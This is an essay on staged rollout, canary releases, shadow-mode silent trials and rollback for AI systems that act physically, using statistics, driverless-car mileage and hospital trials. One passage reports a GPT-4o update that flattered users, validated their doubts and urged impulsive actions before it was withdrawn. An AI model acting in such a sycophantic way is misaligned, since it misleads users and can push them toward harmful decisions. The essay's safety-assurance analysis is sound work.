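# Staged rollout, canary releases and reversibility for AI systems that act in the physical world

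## What are canary releases, feature flags, shadow mode and rollback, and what do they assume?

A staged rollout releases a new version of a system to successively larger groups, with a decision between stages to continue, hold or withdraw. Large software companies routinely release changes this way because some defects will reach users despite testing. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on keeping large services reliable, gives two reasons: a test environment never matches live use exactly, and tests do not cover every situation. Most of Google's own incidents start with a change its engineers have just released.

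Developers now also build AI systems that treat patients, drive vehicles, run industrial plants and work in laboratories. A faulty version of one of these systems can injure someone or wreck equipment, and it is unclear whether a method built for websites limits that kind of damage. The method relies on assumptions that software engineers seldom need to state, because those assumptions mostly hold for websites.

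### One release, from shadow mode to everyone

A hypothetical online shop has a million customers. Its engineers have rewritten the program that calculates the price of each order, and the new version has passed all their tests.

The first live step is shadow mode, in which the new version runs on live inputs and engineers record its outputs but do not act on them. In medicine this is called a silent trial. The shop copies each incoming order to both programs. The old program answers the customer, and the engineers compare the new program's answer with the old one, then discard the new one. They look for crashes, slow responses and differences in price, and their stop rule is that no customer sees the new version while any difference in price remains unexplained. Google calls this traffic teeing and warns that it works less well for systems that keep data from earlier requests. If both programs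 share a store of recent answers, the copied orders fill that store and the new version looks faster than it is.

The canary release comes next. It is the first small live stage, and engineers compare its results with those of the old version, whose users serve as the control group. arc42, a reference site for software architects, puts the canary's usual share of traffic at 1 to 5%. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground, because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people.

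The shop can put exactly 1% of customers on the new program by using a feature flag, a switch that turns one capability on or off without replacing the whole system. Every server holds both programs, and the flag determines which one handles a given order. Hodgson's *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (2017) describes a canary group of a random 1% of users, chosen, for instance, by a calculation on the user's ID number so that the same person always gets the same version. A flag also lets operators undo a change quickly. They can switch off a troublesome feature and leave the rest of the release in place, as AWS, Amazon's cloud business, points out. Without a flag, they may have to wait for the old code to be restored. Meiklejohn's *Reliably Releasing Software* notes that a rollout across thousands of servers can take hours, and that restoring the old code takes just as long.

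The engineers now hold the canary for an observation period, the time a stage lasts before the next one begins. They track failed requests and response times separately for each version, because combined figures can hide a fault. In Google's worked example, a version that fails 20% of requests receives 5% of the traffic, so the error rate for the whole service is 1%, which can be mistaken for normal variation. Google also advises against comparing last week with this week, because customers behave differently on different days. It says the canary must last at least as long as one complete unit of work, which is a fraction of a second for a price calculation but could be months for a course of treatment.

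The engineers write the stop rule before they start. If the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's, the system pauses the rollout and restores the old version, or alerts a human. If the two rates are similar, the rollout continues. The Australian Government's *Statement 36*, part of its guidance for agencies that use AI, similarly reserves automatic return to the last stable version for critical failures that the agency has defined in advance, and leaves everything else to human judgement. With AI, most cases may need that judgement. Burns (2025), in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk on Microsoft's experience with its Azure Copilot, observes that it is rarely clear whether a new model is working or broken. It makes some answers better and others worse, so engineers have to measure many answers to tell whether it is worse overall.

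If the canary passes, the team widens the release. Google's *Testing for Reliability* suggests, as a rule of thumb, 0.1% of traffic on the first day, 1% on the second, 10% on the third and all of it on the fourth, with the upgraded servers in different places each time. Microsoft has moved more slowly. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes four groups, or "rings", that a change passes through, and the change is compared with the old version in each.

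| Ring | Users | Length | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to 1 week | The feature works, and no serious bug worsens basic measures such as crash rate by more than about 10% |
| Other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | As above, and no drop in use of the product |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | Measures of the feature itself improve, nothing else gets worse |
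| General public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | Clear improvement, sometimes after weighing gains against losses |

The conditions become stricter because small groups reveal only large effects. Xia and colleagues give the approximation *n* = 16σ² / (Δμ)², where *n* is the number of users needed in each version's group, μ the average of the measure, σ its standard deviation and Δ the relative change the engineers want to detect. Detecting a change half as large requires four times as many users. Waiting longer helps only modestly because the same people keep coming back. In the first ring for Office 365, seven days were enough to detect a 10% change in a crash measure, and fourteen days lowered the detectable change only to about 8%.

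Engineers may need a rollback, which restores the previous version of the system, at any of these stages. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that when a team at Google suspects a new release is causing a problem, it normally rolls back first and investigates afterwards, and nobody treats a request to roll back as an accusation. Quick repairs written under pressure have often failed to fix the problem or made it worse. Hilton also recommends rolling back every few weeks, even when nothing is wrong, to check that the rollback process still works.

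### How much harm a canary prevents

To a first approximation:

harm = exposure × failure rate × time until withdrawal

Exposure is the number of people, machines or sites that a version can affect at a given stage. The failure rate here is the number of harmful failures per customer per hour, and time is counted until the last customer is back on the old version. Suppose the shop's new program overcharges one customer in a thousand every hour, and the engineers take two hours to notice and withdraw it. Releasing it to everyone at once, as CrowdStrike did with the faulty update that caused the 2024 outage, results in 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 2 = 2,000 overcharges. A 1% canary results in 10,000 × 0.001 × 2 = 20.

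The hundredfold reduction in overcharges depends on the two hours being the same in both cases. Google states this assumption openly, but it favours the canary, because a smaller group produces fewer failures for anyone to notice. Suppose the engineers notice only after 50 overcharges and then need two hours to withdraw the release. The full release reaches 50 in three minutes and adds 2,000 during the withdrawal, for a total of 2,050. The canary takes five hours to reach 50 and then adds 20, for a total of 70. The reduction is still large, but it is now about 29-fold.

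More generally, if it takes *k* failures before anyone notices, then

harm = *k* + (exposure × failure rate × time from notice to withdrawal)

and a smaller stage reduces only the second term. For overcharges nobody minds the *k*. If each failure is a death, *k* may be most of the harm, and the way to reduce it is better detection, or a test that puts nobody at risk.

Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* (2025), an essay by a reliability engineer, adds two caveats. When a fault passes through every stage undetected, a gradual rollout makes it harder to trace, because errors increase over days instead of jumping at release. Harm also need not grow in proportion to time, since a one-hour outage can do more harm than two half-hour outages. Google's calculation is also narrower than the formula suggests, because it counts failed requests and a footnote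 excludes incidents such as data leaks, where the damage remains after the service recovers.

### Restoring a model and undoing its effects

Rolling back the shop's pricing program changes which program prices the next order. Customers whom the canary overcharged don't get their money back until the shop refunds them, and if the program had leaked their card numbers, the shop could not undo the leak.

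Rolling back can cause problems even when only software is involved. A new version may change the layout of its database, leaving the restored old version with a layout it wasn't designed for or tested with. Hilton recommends first installing an intermediate release, identical to the old version except that it can handle the new layout. The team then changes the database and adds the new features last, so that there is always a safe release to return to. Similarly, arc42 notes that when a canary is rolled back, traffic returns to the old version immediately, but whether the results are then correct depends on what the canary wrote to shared data.

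The problem already extends to AI models that talk to people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that the company rolled out on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Three days is a tolerable recovery time by software standards, but restoring the earlier model could not undo what a user had already done on the updated model's advice. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that when AI agents revise their own instructions and tools, a rollback restores the agent's configuration but cannot undo irreversible actions outside it. Lonkar's framework is statistical and has not been tested on a real agent, but this point hardly depends on such a test.

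Rolling back a model that controls a machine raises a physical version of Hilton's database problem. The old model has to take over wherever the new one stopped, perhaps with a load half lifted or a tank half full, but its good record comes from situations that its own actions had produced. Hilton's remedy of preparing the old version for the changed state before the new one goes live seems sensible here too, though it protects only the handover and can't undo damage the new model has already done.

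### Five assumptions

Staged rollout works well in software when the following five things are true. The physical examples are plain illustrations, not reported cases.

1. **The first group resembles the rest.** Otherwise the failure rate in the canary says little about the failure rate later. A random sample takes care of this on a website; volunteers do not. When Microsoft tried a new default view in Word for Android on outside volunteers, most of those who sent comments liked it. The measurements that Xia and colleagues report were less kind: engagement rose among people who edited documents, about 30% of users, and fell among those who only read them. The Word team redesigned the feature. *Physical example:* a company tries a delivery robot in a flat, dry city and then sends it to a hilly one with icy pavements. No calculation on an ID number spreads one robot thinly over every climate.

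2. **Harm shows within the observation period.** The latency of harm, the time between a harmful action and the first sign of the harm, has to be shorter than the stage. In software it usually is. Spotify, on the page for its own rollout product, says that crashes and slowdowns tend to appear within hours, and suggests a day or two at a low percentage. On Google's four-day schedule, a fault with a latency of one week reaches every user before anyone sees the first sign of it. *Physical example:* a dosing program sets a drug slightly too high, and the patients' kidneys fail months later.

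3. **Harm to each exposed unit is small.** A canary lets a few people meet a fault so that many do not. That is easy to defend when the fault is a page that fails to load. The harm formula hides this assumption, because it counts failures and does not weigh them. *Physical example:* a firm with 200 chemical plants tries new control software at one of them. Its exposure is 0.5%, and an explosion there kills the people on that site all the same.

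4. **Restoring the old version restores the situation.** Only then does withdrawal stop the clock in the formula. *Physical example:* a logging machine misreads the boundary markers and fells a neighbour's old oaks. The operator reinstalls last month's software within minutes, and the oaks stay on the ground.

5. **Units fail independently, so a small stage predicts a large one.** If one user's failure has no bearing on the next user's, ten times the exposure means ten times the failures, and engineers can extrapolate. Google finds that most bugs behave this way and calls them faults of order one. In a fault of order two, one user's request damages data that a later user's request may read, so failures grow with the square of the traffic. While traffic is growing exponentially, engineers can estimate the order as *U* = *RK*/*C*, where *C* is the number of failure reports so far, *R* the current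 rate of new reports and *K* the time in which traffic grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. At tenfold growth a day, *K* is roughly 10 hours and 25 minutes. With 40 reports in hand, about four new ones an hour point to order one and about eight to order two. *Physical example:* new software makes electric-car chargers start at the stroke of midnight. A thousand of them do no harm, and a million on one grid bring it down. This is a correlated failure, in which many copies fail together because they share a model, a supplier or a triggering event. Google's estimate would give no warning of it, since it needs some failures to count, and at 1% of the chargers there are none.

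## What can a small, short first stage reveal about rare or delayed harm?

The first two assumptions can fail even if the first group resembles the rest perfectly. The group may be too small to contain one case of a rare harm, or the stage may end before a delayed harm appears. Engineers can calculate both limits before they release anything.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that every use of a system, such as a trip or a dose, carries the same probability *p* of a harmful failure, and that one failure has no bearing on the next. The probability of *n* uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A team that has seen no failures wants to know how large *p* could still be. By convention it rules out any *p* that would have made so clean a record less than 5% likely, so the largest *p* left satisfies

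(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a system has no failures in *n* trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To rule out a failure rate above *p* at the same confidence, a team needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

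| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Chance that 1,000 trials show no failure at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 99.99% |

A first stage of 1,000 uses will almost certainly reveal a failure if the system fails once in 100 uses, but usually won't if it fails once in 10,000. Utah's threshold for an AI that renews prescriptions is 250 renewals. Even if all 250 are faultless, the system's failure rate could still be 1.2%.

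The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 3/*n* would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe, which also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that these two kinds of confidence mean very different things, although people base decisions on both. The rule also holds only if failures are independent, so it does not cover failures that appear only when many copies run at once.

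### Road deaths and 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

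The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence. Less serious harm is more common, so it takes far fewer miles to measure. The equivalent minimums are 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

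Fleets have since reached the mileage that looked impractical in 2016. Waymo reports about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, across five metropolitan areas. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, a French news report, the company has more than 4,000 cars and added 50 million of those miles in three months. At that pace, the fleet would drive 275 million miles in about sixteen months.

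However, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), an Arizona news report, describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after an oncoming car hit him. The human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts too. With one death, the same statistical test requires about 435 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. Driving the 11 billion miles would take more than fifty years at the current pace, although if a fleet halved the death rate, roughly 1.1 billion miles could be enough to show the improvement.

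The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo counts 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. These are the company's own figures, but an independent study also found that its cars crash less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, over about 50 million miles. Clubic reports, however, that the robotaxis' crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate. A gap that small may well be chance, but it still suggests that a good average over several cities is weak evidence about the next one.

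None of this evidence came from a small first stage. Waymo had to put thousands of cars among the public to drive 271 million miles. Ideally, the evidence would have justified that exposure before it happened.

### Building confidence in steps

One reply is that the next step doesn't require proof of lifetime safety. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for aircraft. An airliner type may fly tens of millions of times, and test flights cannot show that every flight will be safe. But test flights may support confidence in the first six months of service with a small fleet, and experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six with a larger fleet.

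In a talk to reliability researchers, Strigini (2025) uses a short calculation to explain why even a modest period of operation without a mishap is valuable. Suppose a developer's analysis puts the chance of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. After 500 missions without a mishap, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of less than 0.1% that the analysis is wrong, and the chance of a mishap on the next mission falls to about 1 in 135,000.

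How much a clean first stage should raise confidence in a system depends on how often a flawed version would fail. If it would fail once in 10,000 missions, 500 clean missions should barely raise confidence, because the flawed version would usually complete them too. A short first stage is good at finding systems that are much worse than their developers think, but it usually misses those that are only moderately worse.

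Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this into a method that does not require anyone to guess how bad the bad case is. It starts from a prior probability *P* that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. The system then completes *T* uses without a mishap, and the operator wants to know whether it will get through another *kT*. If it does have a fault, with failure rate *q*, the chance that the fault stayed hidden so far is *x* = (1 − *q*)ᵀ. The probability of no mishap in the next *kT* uses is

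[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest answer. With *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, that value is about 0.69, and the answer is 0.94. A worse fault would probably have caused a mishap already, and a milder one would probably take longer to cause one. The clean record lowers the probability of this middling fault only from 10% to about 7%. Such a fault has an 84% chance of causing a mishap during the next five periods, so the overall risk is 6%.

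With a 90% prior and one accident-free year, the operator of a driverless truck fleet in a mine could therefore be 94% confident that the next five years will also be accident-free, provided the fleet stays the same size. A growing fleet would use up the permitted amount of operation sooner. Bishop and colleagues calculate the prior needed for 95% confidence, and how long that confidence lasts when vehicles are added at a constant rate.

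| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior needed for 95% confidence | Time ahead for a steadily growing fleet, as a multiple of time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 |

The speed of growth is therefore a safety setting. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years before a factory starts adding ten a month, and the period covered by 95% confidence falls to 10 months. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never falls below 15.4 months. By the same reasoning, if a fleet doubled every week with *k* = 5, the period would stay at log₂ 6, or about 2.6, weeks, however long the fleet's clean record became.

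The table also shows how much of the confidence comes from the prior. To be 95% confident about a future period ten times as long as the operating record, an operator must already be 93% confident before counting that record. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this, and their historical examples suggest caution. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both came from expensive programmes with extensive checking.

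For AI, the prior is probably the weakest part of the argument. A simple emergency brake in a mine may deserve 90% confidence that it has no dangerous fault, but Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have much confidence of that kind in a car that relies on machine learning and drives on public roads. For such a car they start from a looser claim, such as 80% confidence that the accident rate is below 1 in 100 million kilometres. If the developer accepts a 10% risk of a mishap during each extension of the test, this gives *k* = 3. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 vehicle-months justify another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. The approximation holds for about a million kilometres of driving in all, which is enough for a pilot, but comparing road deaths would take several hundred times more.

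The method has other conditions:

- Past use must be a fair sample of future use, as with any canary.
- Neither the system nor the way people use it may change.
- There must be no mishaps. A single one removes all the confidence, which is reasonable in a pilot but makes the method useless for a large fleet, where even an acceptably safe car will eventually crash.

The records must also be detailed enough to distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor whose log records failures without showing whether each was a false alarm or a missed danger. They find that an assessor using such data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

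### An update and the miles before it

Every calculation so far assumes that the system stays the same, but software teams update often, and strictly, each update resets *n* to zero. Waymo's total almost certainly spans many software versions. Suppose one version ran the whole fleet for three months and drove 50 million miles without a death before it was replaced. By the rule of three, that record would rule out only death rates above 6 per 100 million miles for that version, about five and a half times the human rate.

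Discarding all the earlier evidence after a small change seems too strict. Bishop and colleagues note that if developers can show convincingly that an update has not made the system less safe, they can count the old version's record towards the new one, and any error will be on the cautious side. But this is hard to show. With machine learning, they add, a repair cannot be assumed to reduce the failure rate, which may go up and down from one version to the next.

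Evidence from an old setting has limited value when the assessor is unsure whether the new setting is worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a case in which a vehicle moves to a new setting with fewer difficult situations. The assessor begins with 80% confidence that the vehicle meets its target and 90% confidence that the new setting is no worse than the old. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises this to about 89.9%. Further scenarios from the old setting add almost nothing, because they cannot resolve the assessor's doubt about the change.

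Staged rollout gives teams an awkward incentive to leave a system unchanged so that they can keep the evidence from the canary. Repairing a fault found in the canary appears to improve the system, but the team loses much of that evidence.

### Harm that appears late

Delay causes a different problem, which a large sample does not solve. Suppose exposure doubles every week and a harm takes six weeks to show. By the time the harm appears in the first group, exposure has doubled six times, to 2⁶ = 64 times its original level. If the first group was 100 patients and the new version harms one in a hundred, doctors see one injured patient when 6,400 have been treated and about 64 have been harmed, most without symptoms yet. Rolling back that day protects new patients, but the other 63 still fall ill over the following six weeks.

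In general, if exposure doubles every *D* weeks and the latency is *L* weeks, it grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

between a harm and its first sign. Starting with a smaller group does not help if the doubling schedule stays the same. Suppose the version harms only one patient in a thousand. The first injury is then likely only when about 1,000 people have met the version. Its first sign comes six weeks later, when exposure has reached 64,000 and, again, about 64 people have suffered the harm. The smaller group, or the rarer harm, postpones the discovery without reducing the number of injuries, unless the rollout runs out of people first. Slower growth does reduce it. With a doubling every three weeks the number is about four, and with one every six weeks it is two.

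To find a delayed harm before widening the release, a team has to expose enough people for the harm to occur, wait until it would have shown in the last of them, and then make a decision:

observation period ≥ time to expose 3/*p* people + latency + time to decide

A hospital group that wants to rule out a harm affecting one patient in a thousand needs 3,000 patients. At 500 patients a week, treating them takes six weeks. If the harm then takes another six weeks to show and the review takes one, the stage lasts 13 weeks.

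Automating a release does not shorten the wait for evidence about accuracy. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic procedure for releasing retrained prediction models and reports tests on 13 data streams, some partly artificial. The correct answer for each prediction arrives after a delay, so the canary stage can compare the retrained model with the current one only on cases old enough to have an answer. Any rollback that depends on accuracy is therefore late by at least that long. Checks that don't need answers, such as whether the incoming data look corrupt, can run immediately.

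Their results also show that holding back an update can lower performance, because the old model stays in use for longer and may be worse. When retraining was penalised no more than one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall score on 11 of the 13 streams. However, every error in that test counted the same and none was permanent, so the result is weak evidence about releases that can injure people. Kalra and Paddock raise a similar concern about cars, where a test that fails to recognise a safer vehicle leaves people exposed to human drivers for longer. A long observation period is easier to defend when the existing system is already fairly safe.

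The formula also requires a value for the latency, and nobody has one for a harm they haven't anticipated. A hospital can wait six weeks for kidney damage to appear if it knows that the drug can damage kidneys. A stage with no observed harm, however long it lasts, provides no evidence about harms that take longer than the stage to appear.

### Early indicators

One way to shorten the wait is to track something that happens sooner or more often than the harm. Safety researchers call such measures leading indicators. For cars, they include near misses and human takeovers. The injuries and deaths themselves are lagging indicators. According to Bishop and colleagues, the main concern about leading indicators is working out how they relate to actual safety.

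The relation matters because an indicator supplies only part of the answer:

rate of harm = (rate of indicator × chance that the indicator leads to harm) + rate of harm without any indicator

A canary can measure the rate of the indicator quickly. The other two quantities have to come from earlier experience in which people observed both the indicator and the harm, and a new version can change either of them. For example, a delivery vehicle's developers might count hard braking as a near miss. A new version that detects pedestrians later may brake hard more often and hit more of them. A version that never detects some pedestrians may brake hard less often, which would look like an improvement in the canary.

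Waymo's figures show that the relation between two kinds of harm can shift even when both are well measured. The 95% reduction in serious crashes amounts to 55 fewer, which implies about 58 for human drivers and about three for Waymo. If serious crashes had fallen by only 82%, as injury crashes in general did, Waymo would have had about ten. Predicting serious crashes from injury crashes would therefore have overestimated them by a factor of about three, though three crashes are too few to fix that factor precisely. Predicting deaths from the injury figures relies on the same kind of relation, and there are even fewer deaths to check it against.

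An indicator is more trustworthy when people understand how it leads to the harm and have seen it do so in earlier versions. A rise in a blood marker that usually precedes kidney failure is a good reason to stop a dosing program early. The absence of a rise is a weaker reason to continue, since the new program may damage something the marker does not measure. When an indicator's link to the harm is only plausible, it is probably sensible to stop the rollout after a bad reading but not to shorten the observation period after a good one.

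## Can shadow mode test an AI whose actions change what happens next?

Unlike a canary release, shadow mode exposes nobody to a new system's mistakes, so a hospital can run the system on every patient and collect the 3,000 or 30,000 trials needed to detect a rare fault. For some faults, this evidence is as good as evidence from live use. But hospitals mostly adopt AI to change how they treat patients, and a silent trial leaves treatment unchanged, so it can't show the effects of those changes.

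### What a silent trial catches

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes a trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and estimates which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On old images held back from training, its AUROC was 0.90, which means it would rank a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one 90% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

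From August to December 2020, the clinic treated its patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit. The team recorded the predictions but didn't show them to the clinicians. The researchers later checked which children had gone on to surgery and compared the predictions with those outcomes. The AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model had classified all 523 kidney scans as obstructed, so it missed no obstructions but didn't distinguish obstructed kidneys from unobstructed ones.

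The team suspected drift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks against 61, and the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the score rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans, where it scored 0.91.

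*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reviewing the differences between the two groups beforehand could have saved time. That is probably true, but a review finds the fault only if someone thinks to check the file format, whereas a silent trial reveals it either way.

Small numbers are still a problem. Kwong and colleagues report that the final model detected every obstruction in girls, but the second trial contained only six scans of girls with an obstruction. By the calculation in the previous section, detecting six out of six is compatible with a miss rate as high as 39%.

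A silent trial can also measure things other than accuracy. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026), a review of AI in women's reproductive health, lists data availability, whether the data arrive in time, how many alerts the system would produce, and calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 20 of every 100 patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk have the event.

Alert volume was central to a silent deployment in the British health service. For *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system in seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester for two months in 2024. The system can detect 124 findings on a chest X-ray, and each hospital has to choose which of them should move an X-ray up the reporting queue. The researchers ran it on 13,802 X-rays requested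 by family doctors and on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, then compared three sets of findings. I calculated the daily numbers below by dividing the totals by 60 days.

| Findings that give an X-ray priority | Known cancers flagged | Requested X-rays flagged | Flagged per day, all trusts | Flagged per cancer found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 that were over five times as common in the cancer group | 90.8% | 10.8% | 25 | 12 |
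| All 41 that might deserve priority | 97.3% | 37.9% | 87 | 39 |
| 32 that clinicians chose | 95.9% | 21.6% | 50 | 23 |

The clinicians chose the 32 findings. The number of flagged X-rays was measured directly, and a manager needs it to plan the radiologists' work. The last column is weaker evidence. Two months is too short to learn which of the 13,802 patients had cancer, so Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% did. The cancer group included only tumours where the radiologist had originally reported an abnormality, so the 95.9% does not cover tumours that radiologists overlook. The clinicians also chose their findings using the same data that produced the score. Some of the researchers work for the companies that supply the AI and the platform it ran on.

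### What most silent trials leave out

Both of these trials are more thorough than most. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) searched three databases for trials published between 2015 and 2025 and included 75 of the 891 articles it found. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical scores such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians at the site established about the patients, and those that did varied widely in how thoroughly they checked. The articles included relatively little information about the people who would use the system. The review found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial in a hospital, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes Tikhomirov's complaint that some trials used measures with no clinical value.

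Several of the same researchers belong to Project CANAIRI, an international group that is writing such guidance. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals use the silent period to test data security and the fit with staff routines as well as accuracy, choose the thresholds that separate risk categories, check whether the system works equally well for different local groups, and involve patients. McCradden, who leads the project, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

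A mandatory silent trial would probably stop many systems like the first version of the kidney model. But hospitals might treat a pass as evidence that the system helps patients, which even a perfect silent trial does not provide.

### A sepsis alert that changes its own score

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure during an infection. Staff who see the warning give fluids and a steroid, which may prevent the shock.

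In a hypothetical example, 1,000 ward patients have sepsis, and 100 of them will go into shock under present care. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The first column of the table shows what a silent trial would record. The other columns show what would happen if staff treated every flagged patient, depending on how well the treatment works.

| | Silent trial | Live, treatment useless | Live, treatment prevents half of shocks | Live, treatment prevents 90% |
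|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks among the 200 flagged | 80 | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Shocks among the other 800 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Alerts followed by shock | 40% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Shocks preceded by an alert | 80% | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| Shocks prevented | 0 | 0 | 40 | 72 |

The silent trial gives the same result in all three cases. It shows that the model can predict who is heading for shock, but not whether acting on the warning would prevent 72 shocks or none. It also can't reveal harm from the treatment. If the extra fluid injured one in ten of the 120 flagged patients who were never going into shock, the live system would injure 12 people, but the silent trial would have recorded no injuries.

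After release, the usual accuracy scores are worse than uninformative, because the alert that saves the most patients has the lowest ones. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint, simulate this effect. When alerts raised the proportion of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts came out about 65% below its true value, although the model had not changed. They derive a correction:

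true share of correct alerts = observed share − (change in the overall shock rate caused by the alert / share of patients flagged)

If the treatment prevents half of the shocks, the overall rate falls from 10% to 6%. The formula then gives 0.20 − (−0.04 / 0.20) = 0.40, which matches the silent trial. But to use the formula, a hospital must already know how much the treatment helps.

The opposite error, in which a harmful model looks accurate, is more dangerous. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with failing lungs, in a hospital that denies an artificial lung to anyone below 10%. The patients die without it, and a model retrained on these deaths predicts 0%. The 9% might have been perfectly accurate in a silent trial. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model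 can harm patients in this way and still rank them well by risk after release.

### Estimating the result from old records

Joshi and colleagues recommend a partial remedy called off-policy evaluation. A policy here is a rule for choosing an action, such as when to give fluids. The method estimates the results of a new policy from records gathered under the old one, by giving more weight to the cases in which staff happened to do what the new policy would have done. In its simplest form, each recorded outcome has the weight

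*w* = (probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that the old policy took it)

and the estimate is the average of *w* × outcome.

Suppose a larger hospital has records of 1,000 flagged patients. Doctors gave early fluids to 100 of them, chosen more or less at random, and 10 of those went into shock. Of the other 900, 180 went into shock. The new policy would treat everyone, so each treated patient has a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10 and each untreated patient has a weight of zero. The estimate for the new policy is 10 × 10 = 100 shocks, compared with the 190 that occurred under the old policy.

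The estimate becomes less reliable as the recommended action becomes rarer in the records. If doctors had treated only 10 patients and one had gone into shock, the estimate would again be 100, but a second case of shock would have doubled it. If they had treated nobody, the formula would divide by zero. No algorithm can recover outcomes missing from the records, though it can substitute an assumption. This is a problem for testing AI, because a system that only recommends what doctors already do is hardly worth installing.

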